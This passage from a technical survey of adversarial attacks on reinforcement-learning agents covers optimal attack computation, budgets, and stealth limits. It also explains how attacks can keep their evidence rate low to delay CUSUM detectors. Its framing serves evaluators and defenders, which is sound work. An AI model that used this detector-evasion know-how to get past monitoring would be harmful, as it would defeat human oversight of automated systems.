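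Zhang and colleagues compute the worst-case values by repeated sweeps. They start with a guess for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and use the results as the next guesses. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its original size.

In Russo and Proutiere's earlier model, one decision likewise covers the whole step. The attacker reports $\hat s$, and the environment moves according to

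$$\overline{P}(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

which averages over the actions the victim might take. They point out that if the victim's policy is deterministic, a report matters only through the action it induces. The attacker doesn't have to compare thousands of false camera images if they lead to only five different actions. It needs just one image for each action it can induce, although finding those images may be hard. The same reduction works for other objectives, as in *RAT* (2024), where the attacker's reward represents human preferences about how the victim should misbehave.

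### A worked example

Suppose a victim starts in a home state and has three possible actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its policy chooses $a$ there, but the attacker can show it one false observation that makes it choose $b$ and another that makes it choose $c$.

| Action in the home state | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ (no manipulation) | 1 | The victim stays in the home state |
| $b$ | 0 | The victim stays in the home state |
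| $c$ | 0.5 | The victim moves to a state worth 0 forever |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the undisturbed victim's value is 10. The attacker wants to minimise this value and can falsify the observation at every step. If $V$ is the home state's value under the best attack, the recursion becomes

$$V = \min\{\,1 + 0.9V,\;\; 0.9V,\;\; 0.5\,\}$$

where the three terms correspond to $a$, $b$ and $c$. The only solution is $V = 0$. The attacker induces $b$ at every step, and the victim never earns anything.

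Because $c$ does permanent damage, an attacker who judged each action by the victim's undisturbed value would choose it. Such an attacker would calculate 10 for $a$, $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for $b$ and 0.5 for $c$, and the victim would end up with 0.5. Russo and Proutiere found this mistake in the older gradient attacks. The victim would collect the 9 points for $b$ only if the attacker stopped. If the attacker could interfere only once, $c$ would be the right choice.

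Solving the same problem by sweeps, starting from the undisturbed value of 10, shows the correction happening:

| Sweep | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Value of $c$ | New estimate of $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.405 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

In the first sweep the best choice is $c$, for the reason just given. From the second sweep onwards it is $b$, and the estimate falls by a tenth each time towards 0. An evaluator who stopped after one sweep would get both the attack and the value wrong.

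Zhang and colleagues' algorithm can easily stop too early, because it ends when the largest change in a sweep falls below a chosen threshold. The remaining error can be as much as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that change, or nine times when $\gamma = 0.9$. In the third sweep, the estimate changes by 0.045 but is still 0.405 from the true value, exactly nine times the change.

The starting guess determines the direction of the error. Sweeps that start from the undisturbed values approach the worst case from above, so stopping early makes the victim look more robust than it is. Sweeps that start from the lowest reward divided by $1-\gamma$ approach it from below. An evaluator who runs both knows that the true value lies between the two results. In this example, the lower starting point is 0, which is already the answer.

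Small differences in reward can also change the best attack. If the reward for $b$ were 0.1 instead of 0, inducing $b$ forever would give the victim a return of 1, and the attacker would do better with $c$. The choice changes when the reward for $b$ is 0.05, because $0.05/(1-0.9) = 0.5$, which is the victim's return under $c$. A very small error in estimating rewards from data could therefore lead an evaluator to the wrong attack, though near the switching point the resulting error in the worst-case value would also be small.

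### How large the problem becomes

Adding up the four kinds of meta-state gives

$$|\overline{S}| = |S| + |S||\mathcal{O}| + |S||\mathcal{O}||A| + |S||\mathcal{O}||A||\mathcal{R}|$$

The lava grid has 100 cells, 100 possible observations, 5 actions (including staying put) and 3 possible rewards. Ignoring its 20-step clock, this gives 100 + 10,000 + 50,000 + 150,000 = 210,100 meta-states. McMahan and colleagues give $|S||\mathcal{O}||A||\mathcal{R}|$ as an upper bound, but this product is only 150,000 here. Four times the product is always a valid upper bound, and the correction does not affect their main conclusion.

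An evaluator who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker who knows neither can learn the attack through a polynomial number of interactions with both.

"Size" here means the length of a full description that lists every state separately. A robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, already has ten billion combinations of readings. The theorem means the attacker doesn't have to search over whole sequences of manipulations, but a problem with too many states to list is still too large.

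The polynomial result requires either that the environment have finitely many possible rewards or that the attacker be unable to alter rewards. Otherwise there could be infinitely many meta-states $(s,o,a,r)$. If there are no reward attacks, the evaluator can leave $r$ out of the meta-state and use the attacker's expected payoff. Even with reward attacks, the condition is often less restrictive than it looks, because a false reward affects only the current payoff. For example, if the attacker's payoff is $g = -r$ and it can lower any reward by up to 1, it will always lower it by exactly 1, so the evaluator can add 1 to the expected payoff without listing the rewards.

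McMahan and colleagues also describe a much smaller version of the problem for a deterministic victim in a fully observable environment with deterministic rewards. The attacker can then predict the victim's response and the reward, so it can make its decision at the start of the step, and the meta-states are just the environment's states. The lava grid would need 100 meta-states instead of 210,100. But this version allows the attacker only one manipulation per step, on a surface of its choice. To test combinations, such as a false observation together with an altered action, an evaluator has to let each of the attacker's choices include both manipulations.

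Making all the decisions at the start is less attractive when the victim is stochastic, because the attacker would need a plan that lists a replacement for every action the victim might draw. With five actions and no restriction on replacements, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ such plans for each state and observation. If the action attack has its own subtime, the attacker compares five replacements for each of the five possible actions, or 25 options in all.

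### Linear environments

Some environments have too many states to list but a simple structure that a solver can use instead. In a linear MDP, a list of $d$ numbers, called features, describes each state and action, and the transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s') \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The number $d$ is the dimension. Standard algorithms for linear MDPs need an amount of data that depends on $d$ and not on the number of states.

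McMahan and colleagues' theorem states that if the environment $M$ and the victim's policy $\pi$ are both linear, the meta-MDP is linear too, with dimension at most

$$\max\{d(\pi),\, d(M)\} + 1$$

McMahan and colleagues' argument relies on the subtimes because each transition in the meta-MDP then involves only one draw, from $O$, $\pi$, $R$ or $P$, and each of these is linear by assumption. They pad the shorter feature vectors with zeros to equal length and add one entry for the attacker's reward. If the subtimes are merged, the transition rule multiplies $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$ by $P(s' \mid s,a)$, so it contains products of features. They therefore call the merged rule quadratic and say that it lacks the structure linear algorithms need.

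The proof has a gap, however. When the attacker shows $o^\dagger$ in state $s$, the next meta-state $(s, o^\dagger, a)$ must contain the same $s$ and $o^\dagger$, so any meta-state with a different $s$ should have probability 0. The proof's formula uses only $o^\dagger$ and $a$, so it gives those impossible meta-states probability $\pi(a \mid o^\dagger)$ instead. A correct formula needs at least one dimension for every pair of $s$ and $o^\dagger$, because different pairs never lead to the same next meta-state. On the lava grid, with no limit on false observations, there are 10,000 such pairs. The theorem's bound would be at most 501 dimensions, since 500 features are enough to describe the grid's 100 cells and 5 actions. The stated bound is therefore false under the usual definition of a linear MDP.

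Merging the subtimes, on the other hand, does less harm than McMahan and colleagues suggest. If the attacker knows $\pi$, it can average the environment's features over the victim's possible actions:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s') \rangle = \Big\langle \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, \phi(s,a),\; \mu(s') \Big\rangle$$

The right-hand side is again linear, in a new set of features with the same dimension as the environment's. This holds even if the policy is nonlinear, as neural-network policies generally are. Calculating the features requires knowing $\pi$, so this simpler way of applying linear methods to observation attacks is available to an evaluator testing its own agent but not to an attacker who doesn't know $\pi$.

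### Victims with memory

So far the victim has chosen each action from its current observation alone. McMahan and colleagues extend the construction to victims that remember a finite amount of their past by adding the memory $m$ to every meta-state, so that $(s,o)$, for example, becomes $(m,s,o)$. The memory records the interaction as the victim experienced it, with the false observation instead of the true one, the action the victim chose even if the environment received another, and the false reward. The attacker can track this memory because it sees each value the victim receives.

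The effects of some attacks last longer when the victim has memory. An Atari agent that takes four consecutive frames as input will use a false frame in four decisions, so the attacker has to consider how that frame will combine with the next three. Similarly, if the victim's memory includes past rewards and its policy uses them, a false reward can alter its later actions, so the attacker can no longer choose that reward only for its immediate benefit.

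The computing time is still polynomial, but now in the size of a table that gives the victim's action probabilities for every history it can store. The table grows quickly with the number of frames the victim uses. If a game had only 100 possible frames, a victim using four at a time would need a table with $100^4$ entries, or 100 million.

Many agents instead use recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, which summarise the past in a long list of numbers that changes at every step. There are too many possible summaries to list in practice. The victims in three of Gleave and colleagues' four robot games were LSTMs. The paper's formula for $T_\alpha$ includes the state of the game but not the victim's memory, so for those three games it omits information the attacker would need to predict the victim's next move. An exact version would add the network's internal numbers to the state. An evaluator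 can read these numbers from its own agent, but an outside attacker usually can't.

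## Stealth as a limit on each manipulation

The simplest way to make an attack stealthy is to rule out manipulations that would look wrong. This requires no change to the meta-MDP, because the attacker already picks every manipulation from a feasible set $\mathcal{B}$, and the evaluator can exclude conspicuous ones from it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose false observations must look similar to the true ones, so the permitted set depends on what the victim would have seen.

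Removing some of the attacker's possible manipulations doesn't change the transition probabilities or rewards of those that remain. The attacker therefore still faces an ordinary MDP with a deterministic, stationary optimal policy, which the same solvers can find. Enlarging the feasible set never raises the victim's worst-case value, so a lower bound computed for one set also holds for every attacker whose options lie within it.

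### Distance, place and context

Most published attacks limit how far a manipulation may depart from the truth. For false observations the set is

$$B_\epsilon(s) = \{\hat s : \|\hat s - s\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit and $p$ selects the way of measuring. With $p = \infty$, the size of a manipulation is the largest change to any single number in the observation. With $p = 2$, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 0.001 has size 0.001 by the first measure and 0.084 by the second. Russo and Proutiere define the equivalent for action attacks, where the attacker may replace $a$ only with an action $\bar a$ for which $d(\bar a, a) \le \epsilon$, and $d$ can be any distance function. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) proves that a deterministic attack is still optimal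 inside such a set when the attacker wants to maximise the victim's safety cost, or even its reward.

The worst-case value never rises as $\epsilon$ grows, but it may fall in jumps. If a deterministic victim has only a few actions, a larger $\epsilon$ makes no difference until it lets the attacker induce a new action in some state, and then the value may drop sharply. An evaluator who tests a single $\epsilon$ could miss a sharp drop just above it, so it is better to compute the value at several limits.

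A feasible set can also depend on what has already happened in the current step. Suppose an attacker controls both a car's camera and its brakes. An emergency stop on a clear road would look odd to anyone who reviewed the footage, so $\mathcal{B}(s,o,a)$ includes an emergency stop only if $o$ shows an obstacle. The $o$ in the meta-state is the observation after any tampering, so the attacker can show the victim a distant obstacle, wait for it to choose gentle braking, and turn that into an emergency stop. An attacker who controlled only the brakes would have to wait for a real obstacle. The solver finds such combinations automatically because the value it computes for each manipulation takes into account which later manipulations become feasible.

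### The guarded lava grid

In McMahan and colleagues' lava grid, the feasible set depends on place, because the attacker can interfere only in the two unmonitored regions. If $U$ is the set of unmonitored cells, the feasible observations are

$$\mathcal{B}(s,o) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{O} & \text{if } s \in U \\ \{o\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the sets for the other surfaces follow the same pattern. Even so, the best attacks bring the victim's value from 3 down to 0 (state), −100 (observation) and −160 (action), because its usual route runs through the top-right region. After the attack there, the victim never reaches the goal on any of the three surfaces. (A victim that knows where the regions are can walk between them and still earn 3.)

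State attacks do the least damage because the reward rule doesn't penalize the victim when the attacker puts it in lava, and the attack doesn't impair the victim's choice of actions. A policy that is optimal from every cell never steps into lava, because the penalty exceeds what it could earn back in the remaining steps and standing still loses nothing. Every step therefore earns at least zero, so the lowest total any state attack could produce against such a policy is 0, even with no guards.

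An observation attacker can use the same policy to harm the victim, but only through moves that the policy makes somewhere on the grid. A policy that heads for the bottom-right corner probably seldom moves up or left, which may be why observation attacks do less damage here than action attacks.

These feasible sets also permit manipulations that the victim itself could notice. An undisturbed victim moves only one cell at a time, but a state attacker may move it several cells in one step, and an observation attacker may report a jump of the same length. "Unmonitored" must therefore mean that the victim isn't checking for manipulation either.

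### Limiting the number of manipulations

An attacker may also have to limit how often it interferes. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term "magnitude constraint" for a limit on the size of each manipulation and "volume constraint" for a limit on how much data the attacker may alter. To enforce a volume constraint, the evaluator adds the remaining budget to the meta-state. Each manipulation reduces the budget by one, and when the budget reaches zero, the feasible set contains only the true value.

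For observation attacks on a fully observable victim, let $V_k(s)$ be the victim's value in state $s$ when the attacker has $k$ manipulations left. Write $F(s, \hat s; V)$ for the victim's expected return if it sees $\hat s$ now and the next states are worth $V$:

$$F(s,\hat s; V) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The attacker either waits and keeps its budget or interferes and spends one unit:

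$$V_k(s) = \min\Big\{F(s,s;V_k),\; \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} F(s,\hat s;V_{k-1})\Big\}$$

$V_0$ is the victim's undisturbed value. The evaluator uses it to compute $V_1$, then uses $V_1$ to compute $V_2$, and so on. The counter multiplies the number of states by $k+1$, a modest increase.

The earlier example shows how much the budget matters. There, $a$ earns 1 and $b$ earns 0 at each step, while $c$ earns 0.5 once and nothing afterwards. A single manipulation therefore cuts the value from 10 to 9 if it induces $b$, and to 0.5 if it induces $c$. An attacker who minimised only the next reward would choose $b$ and do about a tenth of the possible damage.

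With more manipulations, the best attack induces $b$ until only one is left and then induces $c$. Inducing $c$ earlier would waste the rest of the budget, since there is nothing left to take from the victim afterwards. Each preceding $b$ delays the final 0.5 by one step, so the victim's value is

$$V_k = 0.5 \times 0.9^{\,k-1}$$

An attacker who always minimises the next reward induces $b$ every time and leaves $10 \times 0.9^k$.

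| Manipulations allowed | Best attack | Value under the best attack | Value if the attacker minimises the next reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | $c$ | 0.5 | 9 |
| 2 | $b$, then $c$ | 0.45 | 8.1 |
| 3 | $b$ twice, then $c$ | 0.405 | 7.29 |
| 10 | $b$ nine times, then $c$ | 0.19 | 3.49 |

The attacker who looks only at the next reward needs 29 manipulations to do more damage than one well-chosen manipulation. The table also suggests that a cap on the number of manipulations may protect a victim very little, because a single well-chosen one removes 9.5 of the victim's 10 points.

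McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study budgets in general. Their example is a car that must not run out of fuel anywhere along its route, but an attacker with a fixed budget faces the same kind of problem. They prove that a policy that doesn't depend on past spending can be arbitrarily far from optimal, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. Such a policy must either spend cautiously or risk exceeding the budget. Once the state includes the total spent so far, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP and some deterministic policy is optimal.

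Budgets are harder to handle when manipulations have different costs. An evaluator might set each manipulation's cost by its size and cap the total. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) does this with a single budget for a whole sequence of altered actions, so a large change early on leaves less for later. If the budget only limits the number of manipulations to $k$, the running total can take just $k+1$ values. Arbitrary costs allow far more. For example, if the costs available on 20 successive steps were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, there would be over a million possible totals. McMahan and Zhu show that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, but it is tractable when the costs need only a few digits.

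Their approximation for other cases suits an evaluator well because it gives a valid lower bound on the victim's value. It rounds costs so that the recorded total is slightly too low, which lets the attacker exceed the budget by a small, known amount. The computed attack therefore does at least as much damage as the best attack within the true budget. The bound may be far below the true worst case, though, because McMahan and Zhu also show that a tiny change in the budget can greatly change the optimal value.

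### Choosing the moment

Researchers had set limits on the number of manipulations long before they could compute the best attack within one. Lin and colleagues argued in 2017 that an attacker who alters every frame is more likely to be caught, and that most of those changes achieve nothing anyway. In Pong, a false frame matters when the ball is about to reach the paddle and is useless when the ball is far away. Their attack interfered only when the victim strongly preferred one action, which they measured by

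$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

and compared with a threshold. This is a measure of the victim's confidence, and a victim can be confident about a choice that hardly matters. The measure is also useless for a victim with a fully deterministic policy, since $c(s)$ is then 1 in every state. For agents that compute action values, Lin and colleagues first turned those values into probabilities.

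In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) criticised this rule for considering only the current step and for giving the attacker no direct control over the number of manipulations. Their first attack trains a model to predict the next states, tries every short sequence of induced actions in that model, and strikes if the predicted damage a few steps later exceeds a threshold. For a simulated racing car, they measured damage by how much the attack changed the car's distance from the centre of the road. In one run, the attacker did not strike at step 36 because it predicted too little damage from every sequence, but struck at step 64 after predicting serious damage by step 67.

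One manipulated step was enough in the racing game, and two were enough in Pong and Breakout, whereas the 2017 method needed about a quarter of all steps. A second attack, which used the victim's reward to learn when to act, needed fewer than five steps in four simulated robot tasks. Neither attack is guaranteed to be optimal. The first acts as soon as the predicted damage crosses its threshold, even if a better opportunity would come later. But these small numbers support the conclusion from the $a$/$b$/$c$ example that a low cap on manipulations does not guarantee safety.

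*ACReL* (2021) shows the value of saving some of the attack budget. It trains an attacker with a limited budget to push an agent towards lava by altering the probabilities of where the agent moves. In some runs the attacker used its whole budget at the start, and if that failed, it could no longer interfere. In others it used much of the budget early but saved some for near the end, when the agent had to pass close to the lava to reach its goal.

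Some attacks still limit the number of manipulations, though not always for stealth. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which attacks driving policies, caps both the size of each change and the number of changes, and presents infrequent attacks as desirable partly because they save computing time. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, includes attacks on every $n$th frame, on the grounds that an attacker may have limited computation, bandwidth or access to the sensors. A fixed schedule is useful for checking whether occasional errors build up in such an agent's memory, but it can't show the worst case for that number of manipulations because the attacker doesn't choose when they happen.

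### Does small mean unnoticed?

Papers often treat the size of a manipulation as a measure of stealth. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, states that a smaller $\epsilon$ "ensures better imperceptibility". Its experiments show that attacks do more damage as $\epsilon$ rises, but this doesn't establish that smaller changes would go unnoticed.

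Russo and Proutiere give two reasons to doubt the connection. First, detectability depends on how the victim looks for attacks. A limit on size makes sense if the victim can compare each signal with a reference and measures the difference as the attacker does. Often the victim has no reference, or the attacker doesn't know which measure the victim uses. In Pong, moving the image of the ball by a few pixels changes some pixels from dark to bright, which is about the largest change possible when $p = \infty$, yet the frame still looks normal. Faint speckle over the whole screen is much smaller by that measure but may be easier to spot.

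Their other reason is that a limit on each manipulation ignores the dynamics of the environment. Suppose a car travels 10 metres per step, so its true positions are 10, 20 and 30. If an attacker adds 1 metre each time, the victim sees 11, 21 and 31, which is consistent with a car driving steadily 1 metre further ahead. If the attacker adds 1, subtracts 1 and adds 1 again, the victim sees 11, 19 and 31, and the car seems to brake and then lurch forward. A limit on size alone can't tell these sequences apart, because every manipulation is 1 metre in both. An evaluator could rule out the second by storing the last reported position in the meta-state and limiting how far the next one can be from it.

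Russo and Proutiere compared two attacks on a simulated inventory, where the victim orders stock and the attacker changes the orders. One attack could change each order by at most three units, and the other was designed to give a detector little statistical evidence. Both attacks reduced the victim's reward by similar amounts, but the detectors took roughly three times as long to detect the second. The comparison favours the second attack, because the researchers had optimised it against the kind of evidence the detectors use, and it covers only one problem at one level of damage. It still shows that an attack can be much less detectable than the size-limited one while doing similar harm.

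They also had to bar the size-limited attacker from making some small changes, because these could have made the evidence of an attack infinite. That happens when an attack produces something that could never occur without it. If a shop has 10 items and orders 5, its stock can't exceed 15. If an attacker raises the order to 8 on a day with no customers, the shop ends up with 18 items, and a single stock count exposes the attack.

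*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test because it measures stealth both ways. Its attacks target teams of agents in eight environments drawn from StarCraft battles, football and navigation tasks. The first measure is the largest change to any number in an observation. The second is the F1 score of an anomaly detector that predicts each agent's likely actions and flags improbable ones. F1 combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The figures below are averages over the eight environments.

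| Attack | Agents disturbed | Size of change | Detector's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdapAM, their own method | One, chosen afresh at each step | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| A 2020 attack on a fixed target | Always the same one | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| AMCA | Those that a search picks as important | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| MASafe | All of them, with random noise | 0.35 | 0.88 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the two ends of the table. Their own method makes the smallest changes and is the hardest to detect, while random noise on every agent makes the largest changes and is the easiest to detect. In the middle rows, the fixed-target attack makes smaller changes than AMCA in all eight environments but is easier to detect in all of them. The gaps in F1 score are only 0.03 to 0.05, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The detector examines actions, not the size of the changes to observations,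 so it catches a tiny change that induces a bizarre action more easily than a large change that induces a plausible one.

The size of a manipulation predicts detection even less well across environments. AdapAM made its largest changes, 0.19, in a battle with 27 agents on the victim's side, where the detector's score was only 0.36. Its smallest changes, 0.10, were in a football drill, where the score was 0.67. One misbehaving agent is probably harder to find among 27 than in a small team. Size is at best a rough guide to stealth, so an evaluator shouldn't use it to rank attacks that differ in whom they disturb or what they make the victim do.

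Limiting the size of each manipulation can also make a victim look safer than it is. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best defences based on diffusion models, a type of generative model, can weaken size-limited attacks even when the limit $\epsilon$ is large. Testing such a victim only with size-limited attacks would miss attacks that show it a normal-looking image of the wrong situation.

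Size limits are much easier to justify when they describe errors. Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe $B(s)$ as a set of neighbouring states, such as those within a sensor's margin of error. If a position sensor is accurate to within 2 metres, the states within 2 metres are exactly the ones it might report, whether or not anyone would notice the error. The worst-case value over that set covers every error within the sensor's specification.

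Such limits also lend themselves to guarantees. Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimal attack costs the victim at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute terms and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. The bound requires no model of a detector, nor even of the environment's transitions. An evaluator only has to check how much the policy can change within $B(s)$.

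Ignoring the dynamics makes the guarantee easy to compute but very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the victim's value can't exceed 10, and the bound is 182 times the total variation distance, so it is informative only if no permitted false observation shifts the victim's action probabilities by more than about 5.5 percentage points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit falls to about half a percentage point. For a deterministic policy, the distance is always 0 or 1, so the bound is useful only if no permitted false observation changes the victim's action.

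A feasible set can describe a detector exactly if the detector checks each step separately. Suppose a victim has two position sensors and rejects any reading that differs from the other by more than 3 metres. If the attacker controls one sensor and the other is accurate, exactly those readings within 3 metres of the true position will pass. This does not work for a detector that adds up small discrepancies over many steps, because whether a reading passes also depends on earlier readings. An evaluator who knew the detector could store its running total in the meta-state, as with a budget, but the resulting worst case would apply only to that detector.

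## Stealth as the rate at which evidence builds up

A detector that adds up small discrepancies can catch an attack made entirely of small manipulations. Russo and Proutiere therefore limit how fast an attack gives the victim evidence, not the size of each manipulation. They work this out for action attacks, where the victim can't see the replacement action but can check whether the states that follow are the ones its own actions should produce.

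Russo and Proutiere turned to detection partly because of their bound on the damage, which depends only on the discount factor, the largest reward and how much a replacement can change the distribution of the next state. Since the bound does not depend on the victim's policy, they take it as a hint that some environments may have no robust policy, which would make detection the better defence. The hint is weak, because two policies with the same upper bound on their losses can still lose very different amounts.

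### How a detector adds up evidence

The victim has to detect an attack without knowing when, or even whether, it will start. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. After each observation, the detector either raises an alarm or waits for more data. A more sensitive detector catches attacks sooner but raises more false alarms, so designers first fix the mean time to false alarm, $T_0$, the average number of steps before an alarm when there is no attack. They then look for the detector that catches attacks with the shortest delay.

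In a hypothetical example, a heating system corrects a room's temperature every hour, but random variation leaves the room one degree too cold, at the right temperature, or one degree too hot. An attacker secretly increases every heating command. A detector scores each temperature reading by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under attack to its probability under normal operation.

| Reading | Normal probability | Probability under attack | Score |
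|---|---|---|---|
| Too cold | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.92 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Too hot | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.69 |

The average score is −0.17 per hour in normal operation and +0.17 under attack. The average under attack is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and it measures how much evidence the detector gains per hour.

The standard detector, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total of the scores that never falls below zero. If $z_t$ is the score at step $t$, the total is

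$$C_t = \max\{0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t\}$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Readings of hot, cold, hot and hot give totals of 0.69, 0, 0.69 and 1.39. Without the floor at zero, the total would sink to about −120 in a normal month, and an attack would need another month just to bring it back up.

Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, review the theory behind this rule. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that a threshold of $h = \ln T_0$ keeps the mean time to false alarm at $T_0$ or longer. If the total climbs by $I$ per step on average during an attack, it takes about

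$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln T_0}{I}$$

steps to reach that threshold. Lorden also proved that no detector can do better than this in the limit as $T_0$ grows. His measure of delay is a pessimistic one, which assumes that the attack begins at the worst moment, after the least helpful observations. For CUSUM the worst moment is the very start, when the total is zero, as Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) explain in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. They add that when observations are independent, CUSUM is optimal by this measure for every $T_0$ above 1, and not only in the limit.

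Successive states of an MDP are not independent. In 1998, Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound to dependent data, provided that the average score under attack converges to a constant $I$ and meets some further restrictions on how far it strays from $I$. Under those conditions, CUSUM still attains the bound in the limit.

With a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 steps, $\ln T_0$ is about 9.2. An attack with $I = 0.21$ then goes undetected for about 44 steps, and one with $I = 0.56$ for about 16. These figures are rough because the formula is asymptotic and drops terms that may matter when the delay is short. Under the formula, the delay grows slowly as false alarms become rarer. Raising $T_0$ from 10,000 to a million lengthens the delay at $I = 0.21$ only from 44 steps to 66, whereas an attacker who halves $I$ doubles the delay.

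The formula also assumes that the detector uses the exact change the attack makes to the probabilities. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that, for independent observations, a detector using a wrong or estimated version accumulates evidence at a rate of at most $I$ per step on average, and usually less. The computed delay is therefore close to the shortest the victim could achieve.

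### The information rate of an attack

Let $\nu(a^\dagger \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the attacker replaces $a$ with $a^\dagger$ in state $s$. To the victim, the environment appears to follow the transition rule

$$P^\nu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a^\dagger} \nu(a^\dagger \mid s,a)\, P(s' \mid s, a^\dagger)$$

and the score for one step is $\ln\big[P^\nu(s' \mid s,a)/P(s' \mid s,a)\big]$. The victim's action probabilities cancel out of this ratio, since the victim responds to each state as it always does. Its policy matters only through the states and actions that it encounters.

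The average score over a long attack is the information rate:

$$I(\pi,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\nu,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^\nu(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $d^\nu$ is the long-run share of time that the attacked system spends in each state. Russo and Proutiere call an attack $\varepsilon$-stealthy if $I(\pi,\nu) \le \varepsilon$. An evaluator can choose $\varepsilon$ by deciding how long the attacker needs to stay undetected. For example, to stay undetected for about 100 steps when $T_0 = 10{,}000$, the attacker must keep the rate $I(\pi,\nu)$ at about 0.092 or less.

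*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) had already used a similar limit in control engineering. It defines $\varepsilon$-stealthy attacks through the KL divergence per step and calls an attack strictly stealthy if the total divergence is always zero. In Russo and Proutiere's model, the attacker gains nothing from strict stealth, because transitions keep their normal probabilities for every state and action the victim encounters. The victim therefore passes through the same states with the same probabilities as it would without an attack. Its reward also stays the same, because it depends on the actions the victim intended.

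The conclusion is different if the reward depends on the action the environment carried out. For example, an attacker could switch a shop's orders to a more expensive supplier, which would raise its bills without changing its stock. Russo and Proutiere cover this case by letting the victim monitor its rewards too and adding the KL divergence of the rewards to the rate. The rewards then have to be random, because if prices were fixed, the victim could detect the switch from the first invoice.

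A limit on the rate delays detection, by about 9,200 steps at $I = 0.001$ according to the formula, but doesn't prevent it, because the evidence keeps growing. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) objects to the per-step definition for this reason. It instead requires that no detector's probability of catching the attack ever exceed its false-alarm probability by more than $\varepsilon$. Limits on the divergence of the victim's whole observation history are stricter than a per-step limit in a similar way.

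The rate is also an average over possible runs, so an unlucky attacker may still produce a suspicious series of states and set off the alarm early. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) likewise measures stealth with an average, in its case of the log-likelihood, because this keeps the problem tractable.

### Turning the limit into a linear program

The attacker now wants to maximise its discounted reward subject to $I(\pi,\nu) \le \varepsilon$. Russo and Proutiere say this problem is hard to solve for two reasons.

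The objective and the stealth limit weight time differently. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 20 steps carry 88% of the weight in the discounted reward, while the information rate depends only on the long run. This mismatch complicates the mathematics and leaves a loophole, because the attacker could act conspicuously in states that the system passes through early and seldom revisits, with almost no effect on the long-run information rate.

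The evidence from one replacement also depends on how often the attacker uses the others. In the heating example, suppose the attacker can also turn a command down, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for cold, right and hot. If it chooses up or down at random each hour, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which is much closer to normal than either choice on its own. A constrained MDP needs a fixed cost for each action in each state, which the KL divergence of a mixture doesn't provide.

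Russo and Proutiere get round this with the log-sum inequality, which implies that the divergence of a mixture is never larger than the average of the separate divergences:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^\nu(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{a^\dagger} \nu(a^\dagger \mid s,a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a^\dagger)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)$$

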